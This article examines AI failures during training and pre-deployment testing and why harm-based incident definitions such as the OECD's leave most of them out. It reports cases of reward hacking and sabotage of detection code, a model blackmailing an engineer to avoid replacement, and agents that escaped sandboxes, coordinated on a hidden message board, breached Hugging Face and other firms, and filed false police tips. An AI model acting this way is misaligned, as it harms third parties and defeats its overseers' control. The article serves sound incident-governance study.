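# AI failures in training and pre-deployment testing, and why harm-based incident definitions leave them out

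## How AI systems fail in training and testing, and what incident records are for

An AI incident record is a written account of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Organised efforts to collect these records began around 2018, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). One of the best-known collections is the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that human editors compile from news stories and other published reports. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain serious events.

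Nearly every incident in AIID happened after an AI product had reached its users. But AI systems also fail while their developers are still training and testing them. These failures can be the same kinds that occur after release, and some kinds occur mainly before it. They usually hurt nobody outside the company, and few become incident records.

### The stages of a model's life

A developer builds and releases a model in stages. In training, data or reward shapes how the model behaves. In pre-deployment testing, the developer or an invited tester evaluates the model before release. In internal use, the developer's own staff or systems use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this "internal deployment" and defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Release makes the model available to customers or the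 public.

A company may use a model internally without ever releasing it, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out, and may use its most capable models to help build the next ones. The stages also often overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers test unfinished versions during training and return to training after a bad test, so the date of a failure does not always show which stage it belongs to.

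### The training loop and three ways it goes wrong

Many of the failures covered here arise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it tries. For example, a robot learning to clean an office observes the room through its camera and acts, and a scoring program returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy (the rule that turns what the robot sees into what it does) so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and the process repeats. Developers also use this process to train language models. The model makes many attempts at a maths problem or a piece of code, an automatic checker scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

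The cleaning robot example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave the field much of its vocabulary for such failures. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other mistake in building the system. Three of the problems it describes recur throughout the debate over incident records.

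A *negative side effect* is damage or disturbance that a system causes while pursuing a goal that doesn't penalize it. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across the room and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but in an office the robot could also short out sockets or scrape walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

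*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may block its own vision, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans may make new messes. If a designer notices that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach consumption, the robot can score well by pouring bleach down the drain.

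*Unsafe exploration* covers dangerous or damaging actions that a learning system takes while trying out behaviour. For example, a robot learning to mop should experiment with different methods, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

The robot breaks the vase and shuts its eyes because its reward is faulty, so more learning does not fix either problem. Even a robot that understood its reward perfectly would still shut its eyes. It puts the wet mop in the outlet out of ignorance. Its reward may be exactly right, and it would leave the outlet alone if it already knew about electricity.

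Two years later Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted technical safety problems under three broader headings. Specification problems are gaps between what the designer intended and what the system pursues. Robustness problems appear when a system meets conditions it cannot handle safely. Assurance problems concern whether people can understand and control the system, including whether they can switch it off. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) puts reward hacking under specification and safe exploration under robustness. Side effects also belong under specification, since they and reward hacking both begin with a badly written objective.

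The headings describe causes, and different causes can produce the same damage. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and does not know that vases are fragile, which is a robustness failure. The vase in the 2016 paper broke because the reward did not account for it, which is a specification failure. An observer who saw only the broken vase could not tell which kind of failure had caused it.

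Researchers still use this scheme. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats reward hacking as a problem of specifying the desired behaviour, and CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the three headings to introduce the field. CSET's annotators also applied them to about 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, they found specification failures in 45 incidents, robustness failures in 35 and assurance failures in 16. Some incidents fell under more than one heading, and 22 were unclear. The technical faults that researchers study in training evidently appear in incident records too, at least when they cause harm later.

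### Why exploration failures cluster in training

A system has to try actions whose results it does not know, or it will never find one better than the best it already knows. One standard method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise picks the action currently rated best. With ε at 0.1, a robot that acts 10,000 times will act at random about 1,000 times. Amodei and colleagues note that methods like this do nothing to avoid danger. They add that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random actions, because a system may then follow a bad plan consistently over many steps.

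Most of these failures happen before release, because a released system usually has learning switched off or greatly reduced and has less need to experiment. Some products, however, keep learning from their customers after release.

Developers know that a system's early behaviour is unpredictable, so they limit the harm it can do. The most common safeguard is a simulator, where a simulated robot can repeatedly push a mop into an electrical outlet and waste only computing time. Amodei and colleagues describe others: letting a drone experiment only when it is high enough to be rescued, allowing only actions from which a trusted backup policy could recover, or asking a human before any risky move. None of these safeguards is complete. Simulators leave things out, so some learning in the real world will probably always be necessary, and a system may act too often or too fast for a human to check.

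A fence of this kind mainly protects *third parties*, meaning people or organisations other than the developer, the tester and those who agreed to take part in the test. The developer may still suffer a loss. If a robot helicopter crashes on its maker's test range, the maker's property is damaged even though no third party loses anything.

Exploration failures look very different outside a contained environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) treats the testing of self-driving cars on public roads as exploration at the public's risk. One of its examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, a crash that investigators documented at length. When a simulated car runs over a simulated pedestrian, the simulator records it in a log file, and the developer adjusts the policy and continues.

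Reward hacking is less tied to one stage, but it tends to spread during training. Suppose one in a hundred attempts at a coding task passes the automatic tests by tampering with them. The checker gives that attempt full marks, so the next round of training makes tampering slightly more likely, and the following round starts from that higher rate. *SimHack* (2026), a study of how to forecast this process, defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Closing every loophole beforehand gets harder as models become more capable and their training environments more realistic.

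Models can also have a habit of reward hacking before they start a new task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid worlds, published by DeepMind researchers in 2017, into text for language models. Several of these worlds have an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden one, which measures what the designer wanted. In one world, a boat race, the designer wants the boat to complete laps, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single rewarded square and made no progress round the course.

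The researchers had not told the models what the goal was. When they told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, still well short of the 48 that a reasoning model reached without any instructions. They then trained smaller models directly on some of these worlds, and the gap between observed and hidden reward widened. Those models explored too little and settled on the first behavior that earned reward before they found the safe way to do the task. Nobody could have been harmed in these toy worlds, but the results show that reward hacking can appear during testing as well as training, and that more training does not reliably remove it.

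### What incident records are for

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was modeled on aviation. McGregor (2020) introduced the database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, and argued that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the industry had no shared record of them. Airlines and their regulators do have one, and it separates accidents, which involve loss of life or substantial damage, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns crew members first. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* page still includes this example.

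McGregor partly credits the shared records for an 81-fold decrease in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because safety equipment and crew training also improved over the same decades.

AIID also borrowed from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software security flaws that held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Both CVE and the aviation database accept entries even if nobody was hurt. The aviation database includes the quickly extinguished fire, and CVE can list a software flaw before any attacker has used it.

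People want incident records for several purposes, and harmless failures in training matter more for some than for others. McGregor stresses learning. An engineer building a self-driving car can read about a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking after a camera system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for a pedestrian, and can add such pictures to the car's safety tests. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also describes reports as valuable because practitioners can use them to trace root causes and share the lessons. For learning, it should matter little whether a failure hurt someone. Developers may learn as much from a reward hack that another developer catches in training as from one that reaches customers, and with less harm.

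Incident records also serve to hold companies accountable. McGregor writes that once somebody has listed and published the bad outcomes, no company can go ahead in ignorance of them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that public databases put outside pressure on AI companies to keep their standards up. Accountability is a weaker reason to record training failures, because a contained failure has no victim to whom the developer must answer. A regulator might still want to know that a company had seen a dangerous tendency in testing and released the model anyway.

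Researchers also use the records for counting, for instance to see whether incidents in policing are becoming more common. Such counts are unreliable even for events that did cause harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) advises researchers to check how a database was built before they count with it, and describes underreporting as so widespread that the totals are best read as a lower bound. Including training failures would make counting harder still. After the onset of reward hacking, half or more of a model's attempts are hacks, and if each one had its own entry, they would soon make up nearly all of the database.

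### Few records from before release

Despite the aviation model, many definitions of an AI incident are *harm-based*, meaning that an event counts only if it led to harm or a stated chance of harm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) observe that several policy definitions published in 2024, including the European Union's, require harm to people, rights, property or the environment. In the founding paper, McGregor had already pointed towards the period after release by setting out to answer what can go wrong when someone deploys a system.

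The resulting archive contains few incidents from before deployment. Of the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sorts by timing, 958 fall after deployment, 22 (about 2%) before it and 8 in neither group. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, the share before deployment does not rise above a few percent in any year. Deployment here means use by end users and not just by developers, so the earlier group includes internal use as well as training and testing. The 22 are therefore a generous count of training and testing failures.

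A language model classified the incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview* reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. About half of the incidents are intentional, and the most common type of system involved makes deepfake videos, so much of the archive is misuse that could hardly occur before release. This partly explains why the share of early incidents is so small. But even if all 22 early incidents were unintentional, they would make up less than 4% of the 560 unintentional ones.

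Nobody publishes a count of failures inside training runs, so the 22 cannot be compared with a total. The belief that such failures are most common there is based on how training works. Systems explore mainly during training, which also turns rare hacks into frequent ones. If that is right, most of these failures happen at the stage with the fewest records. Secrecy must account for some of the gap, because an archive built from published reports cannot include what a company never discloses. But disclosure alone would not close the gap, because an editor using a harm-based definition would still have to leave out the cleaning robot and its simulated outlet, even with the complete log.

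## Cases from training runs and tests

Real failures are messier than the imaginary cleaning robot. Definitions of an AI incident are easier to compare when they are applied to the same real events, and thirteen cases from between 2018 and 2026 cover most of the range. The cases differ mainly in how far their effects spread. In three, the effects stayed entirely with the developer. In one of these, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) used its developer's computers for something nobody had asked for and broke the network's rules. Eight affected outsiders during a test, and the last, a car crash, killed a woman.

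Most of the accounts come from the companies whose models misbehaved. These companies hold the logs, so their accounts are detailed, but few outsiders can check them. In only a few cases, a victim or an independent investigator also published an account.

### Failures that stayed with the developer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) describes the *flipped sign* case, which comes from an early OpenAI experiment in training a language model on human ratings. In one task, the model had to continue a passage in a positive tone. Paid raters picked the best of several continuations, and a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

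A model under this kind of training can drift into writing meaningless text that scores well. To prevent that, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward and trained the model to maximise roughly r − βK. The reward is r, and K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the original model. The weight of the penalty is β.

The model was meant to maximise r − βK, where r is the reward and βK is the penalty for straying from the original model. The researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the whole expression and reversed the penalty a second time, which restored it. The model therefore maximised −r − βK, which meant writing the worst possible content in fluent English. If the bug had only reversed the whole expression, the model would have maximised −r + βK, earning points for straying, and would probably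 have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot.

The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, but the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They published the failure themselves as one of several lessons from the project.

Raters scored the output while the model was still learning, so some of them probably read it as it got worse. The researchers suggest giving raters something like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line. The raters had agreed to take part, so they were not third parties, and the model reached nobody else.

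In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave an experimental model documents that described ways to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it on real exercises that Anthropic had used in developing Claude. The model learned to pass the automatic tests without doing the work.

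Besides cheating, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained or instructed it to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. In one of the paper's tests, it tried about 12% of the time to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. The 70% figure in the news report's headline is how often the model hid dangerous intent, not how often it cheated.

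This model existed only for the experiment and put no outsider at risk. The public learned of it because Anthropic wrote the paper. The case was partly staged, since the researchers had supplied the idea of cheating, but the exercises and their loopholes were real.

Reward hacking also occurs when researchers haven't deliberately induced it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent assigned to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Its written reasoning beforehand included the question of whether this was allowed. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that complex cheating of this kind, including searches for hidden files and grading code, became more common as the run went on, and that training then reinforced it.

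The *blackmail test* took place just before a release. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a new model). Testers had the model play an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it access to emails from which it could infer that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

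Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports a rate of up to 96% in similar tests, and zero for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself.

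The testers had deliberately left the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so these percentages measure its behavior under that constraint and are almost no evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Nobody received a threat, because the engineer did not exist. If the engineer and the emails had been real, the same output would have been an attempted crime.

### The mining agent

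*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a security problem during the training of a coding agent called ROME. The agent was practising programming tasks in what should have been a sealed environment. Its developers learned that the firewall of their cloud provider, Alibaba Cloud, had flagged a burst of serious violations coming from the training servers. These included attempts to reach parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

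The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, it found that the suspicious traffic occurred during episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had started the actions itself. In one episode, it opened a remote-access channel from one of the servers to an address outside the company. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency.

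None of this was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The label fits loosely, since it is hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would help an agent finish a coding task. The logs provide much stronger evidence of what the agent did than of why it did it.

The mining agent used its developer's computing power and money, and exposed it to legal trouble and embarrassment. Some traffic went to an outside address, but the team reports no outside victim. Firewall alarms revealed the behaviour but did not immediately end it, and the team later built training data to discourage similar conduct. The public learned of it from the team's technical paper in December 2025.

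### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious of the test cases involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. It began in May and June 2026, when OpenAI started reinforcement learning runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In many of these sandboxes they had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI.

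On May 12 an agent left a note on that server asking whether anyone had found a file it was missing. Other agents began leaving notes there too, using the server as a message board. By May 26 an agent had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed message board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with the problem in July did not learn of its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. On July 4, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

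The test that led to the breach was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software. An agent has to turn a reported flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The main model was an internal one about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks may be impossible. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer for 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the breach came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up. By July 8 they had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access, and they began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

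The agents first went to an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, because it hosted a related test. They found no answers there but kept a foothold for later attacks. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and access to the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Axios also reports that the agents got into a user's account on another, unnamed service.

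The written reasoning shows that at least some agents recognized the problem. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A second paused over whether to run unauthorised code on real infrastructure, until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

All this was reward hacking on a large scale. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read the public paper and code for ExploitGym, in which the grader also checks whether a solution uses the intended flaw, and they concluded that the flag alone would not earn full marks. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so days of further intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

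Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company did not yet know which language model was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network again, and they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to begin shutting down the test runs. OpenAI linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

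OpenAI promised in that first announcement to tighten controls on its infrastructure, even though this would slow research. It later quarantined the main model and delayed some training runs. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue, but came to see it as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

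This case has better outside evidence than most. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes how agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

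### Anthropic's four cyber tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes break-ins at three organisations. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the test environments, which a partner company called Irregular had built, had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its instructions set no limits on where a model could look for the secret. In each run, a single copy of the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic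 puts on its released models.

In the *name mix-up*, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and according to Anthropic's September assessment it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it never stopped for that reason.

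Irregular normally checks that the names it invents do not belong to anyone, but it missed this one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the instructions gave the model addresses inside the simulation where it should find the target. In the vast majority of runs, models stayed inside the simulation.

In the *booby-trapped package* case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it instead. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

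Early in that run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

The *stand-down* involved an internal research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the application had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped without a human telling it to. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the same run, the model kept attacking in most of these reruns, so it may have stopped the first time as much by luck as by good judgement.

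The *failed abort* is the least well understood case. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has examined this run in less depth because it found the run later and the model is older.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed, much as OpenAI's did. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. By September it had stopped taking the models' statements about simulation at face value. It now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning (they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness in pursuing the task.

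The reruns of Claude Mythos 5 are the best evidence for the later view. When researchers edited the record of the run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking at about the same rate, though it acknowledged more often that it might do harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

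In a simulated replica of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic questions how far these rates carry over to the real world, because the replica really was a simulation. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed, with no open connection.

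Nobody noticed the break-ins as they happened. The failed abort went undiscovered for about seven months, and the earliest of the other incidents for about three. Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on July 23 and had found the first three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on July 27. At first it could reach only two of them, and neither had detected anything.

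Anthropic might never have looked for these incidents without OpenAI's announcement. The review missed a batch of runs, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases as serious as these.

### Forms on government websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it considers much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that worked around restrictions on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw on a server, or submitted sensitive forms that they should have left alone. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the agencies,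 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In an automated exercise, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On July 18, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and filled in the page's form for sending tips to the police. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description of a suspect.

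Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not ruled out forms in general. The false tip was marked as spam, and the police say it never went to investigators. They still called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported it "unacceptable".

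This internal test used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released the year before and customers were already using. The test therefore counts as internal use rather than pre-deployment testing, although it would have looked much the same with an unreleased model.

The visa applications are harder to document. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a different model filed 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the US State Department's public website during tests, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so its figures deserve some caution, but the events fit the category of sensitive forms in Anthropic's own report. If the figures are right, most of the applications came after the police tip but before Anthropic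 discovered that its models were submitting such forms.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

### The probing of Epoch AI's website

The *Epoch probe* was reported by its target, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events in October 2026. Agents from tests by a company called Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's public website for weaknesses and impersonated members of staff. The agents did not obtain private data in any of the three events.

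The tests were alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. An outside company was running them, so the outcome mattered to the model's developer, the testing company, and the website's owner, Epoch AI, which had not agreed to take part. Epoch AI lost no data but had to deal with an attempted break-in.

### A death during a road test

The Uber crash was also a failure in testing, but nobody seriously disputes that it was an incident. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel to take over if needed.

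The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The operator had been looking at a phone.

Uber was still developing the system, much as Anthropic and OpenAI were still testing their models. Uber also had safeguards, mainly the operator, but they failed. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test. Her death was in the news by the next day, so its disclosure did not depend on a company's decision.

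### Stage, barrier and affected party

| Case | Stage | What contained or ended it | Who felt the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | Training | Nothing; the run finished | Developer, and probably its paid raters |
| Coding cheat | Training, in a research experiment | Model stayed in the laboratory | Nobody outside the developer |
| Blackmail test | Pre-deployment testing | The company and engineer were fictional | Nobody |
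| Mining agent | Training | Firewall alerts, then an investigation by staff | Developer |
| Hugging Face breach | Training, then testing of an internal model | Security alert, after which OpenAI stopped the runs | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, a user of another service, OpenAI |
| Name mix-up | Pre-deployment testing | No known barrier; a later review found it | A company with the same name as the fictional target |
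| Booby-trapped package | Pre-deployment testing | PyPI removed the package after about an hour | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company |
| Stand-down | Testing of an internal model | The model stopped after breaking in | One company |
| Failed abort | Pre-deployment testing | No known barrier; a later review found it | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |
| Police tip | Internal use, in a test of a released model | Tip marked as spam | Philadelphia police |
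| Visa applications | Internal testing on live websites | Applications still unprocessed when reviewers found them | US State Department |
| Epoch probe | Testing by an outside company | Agents reached no private data | Epoch AI |
| Uber crash | Testing on public roads | Nothing; the safety operator did not prevent the crash | Elaine Herzberg, who died |

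## The OECD definitions of incident and hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It publishes definitions that governments can use in their own laws and databases, but it cannot make companies report anything. It published its definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard in May 2024 in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, after about two years of expert workshops and meetings.

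The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a short version of the definitions, in which an event is an incident if the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm, and a hazard if it is only potentially harmful. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats both definitions, and OECD (2026) still uses the two terms to analyse news reports.

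Under these definitions, a *contained test failure* (misbehaviour in training or testing that stayed within the environment built for it) is usually not an incident. It may be a hazard, depending on how one reads "could plausibly lead to".

### The incident definition, element by element

The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events". The "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

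- (a) injury or other damage to people's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

Under the definition's opening words, an incident can be a single moment, a lasting state of affairs or a chain of events over several weeks. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July, and an editor could treat all of that as one series of events. The OECD chose this wording partly so that several small incidents could add up to a serious one.

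The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition is not limited to finished products, so it covers a partly trained robot policy in a simulator or a language model in a sandbox.

The harm can come from the system's development, use or malfunction. Testing is not listed, but it is part of development, and a tester who runs a model is also using it. Use includes misuse, deliberate or accidental, and uses the developer never intended. Even a system that works exactly as its designer wanted can cause an incident. The OECD also includes harm that arises when several AI agents interact, as they did on OpenAI's message board.

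The harm may follow "directly or indirectly". When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its booby-trapped package to PyPI, the upload itself didn't break into any system. The harm came when other people's computers downloaded and ran the package, which is indirect but clearly within the definition. Experts at the OECD's early workshops warned that such causal chains can be hard to prove, and they wanted guidelines to distinguish causing an incident from nearly causing one and from contributing to one. The final definition has no separate category for contributing, so a case with several causes, such as a badly configured network and a model's reckless actions, can still qualify.

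The OECD interprets the four kinds of harm broadly. It counts psychological harm as harm to health, and critical infrastructure can include financial and electoral systems. Damage to an individual's reputation falls under (c), as part of a breach of fundamental rights. Financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation fall under (d), as harm to property.

The definition also does not require that the system has reached customers, that anyone intended the harm, or that the harm is of a minimum size. The victim may be an individual, a group, an organisation or society at large. Neither the definition nor the OECD's clarifications mention third parties, so the organisation could be the developer.

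That omission affects even the flipped-sign case. The paid raters were not third parties, but if the model's sexually explicit text distressed one of them badly enough to count as psychological harm, the training run was an AI incident under (a).

### Harm, not stage, keeps most training failures out

A harmless training failure meets every part of this definition except the requirement of harm. For example, an experimental Anthropic model learned to fool automatic tests and then tried to sabotage safety code. This was an event involving an AI system during development, but it led to none of the four harms, so it was not an incident under the definition.

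The OECD's own example of harm before release is training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before the developer has deployed the model widely. That infringement would be an incident even if the training run went perfectly and the model behaved well. By contrast, training a model that sabotages safety tools could cause no incident if the model stays in a sealed laboratory and causes no harm.

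Under the OECD definition, whether an event is an incident depends on whether it caused harm, not on the stage at which it happened. The blackmail test and the name mix-up both took place in pre-deployment testing of Claude models. In the blackmail test, the model threatened an engineer who did not exist, and nobody was harmed, so it was not an incident. In the name mix-up, the model got into a real company's database and deleted records, which is harm to property, so it was an incident. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg also caused an incident, and a commercial robotaxi that did the same thing would have caused one too.

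Incident definitions in other fields can exclude events because of the stage at which they happen, or include events that cause no harm. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, published in October 2023, collected definitions from many fields as part of a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The European Union's regulation on medical devices defines an incident as a malfunction or similar fault in a device "made available on the market", which excludes faults in devices that have not reached the market. An AI definition modelled on it would leave out the name mix-up, even with a real victim, because Anthropic was still testing the model.

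An international standard for systems and software engineering defines an incident as an "anomalous or unexpected" event, condition or situation at any time in the life cycle of a project, product, service or system, whether or not it causes harm. Under that definition, the coding cheat, the flipped sign and the mining agent are all incidents. A standard for industrial control systems counts any event that violates the system's security policy as an incident, which would also cover the mining agent if its training servers were a control system.

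The OECD found that technical standards usually define an incident as an unexpected event that could cause harm, whether or not it does. The OECD chose a narrower definition than the one many engineers use. An engineer and an official may therefore agree about everything that happened in a contained test failure but disagree about whether it was an incident.

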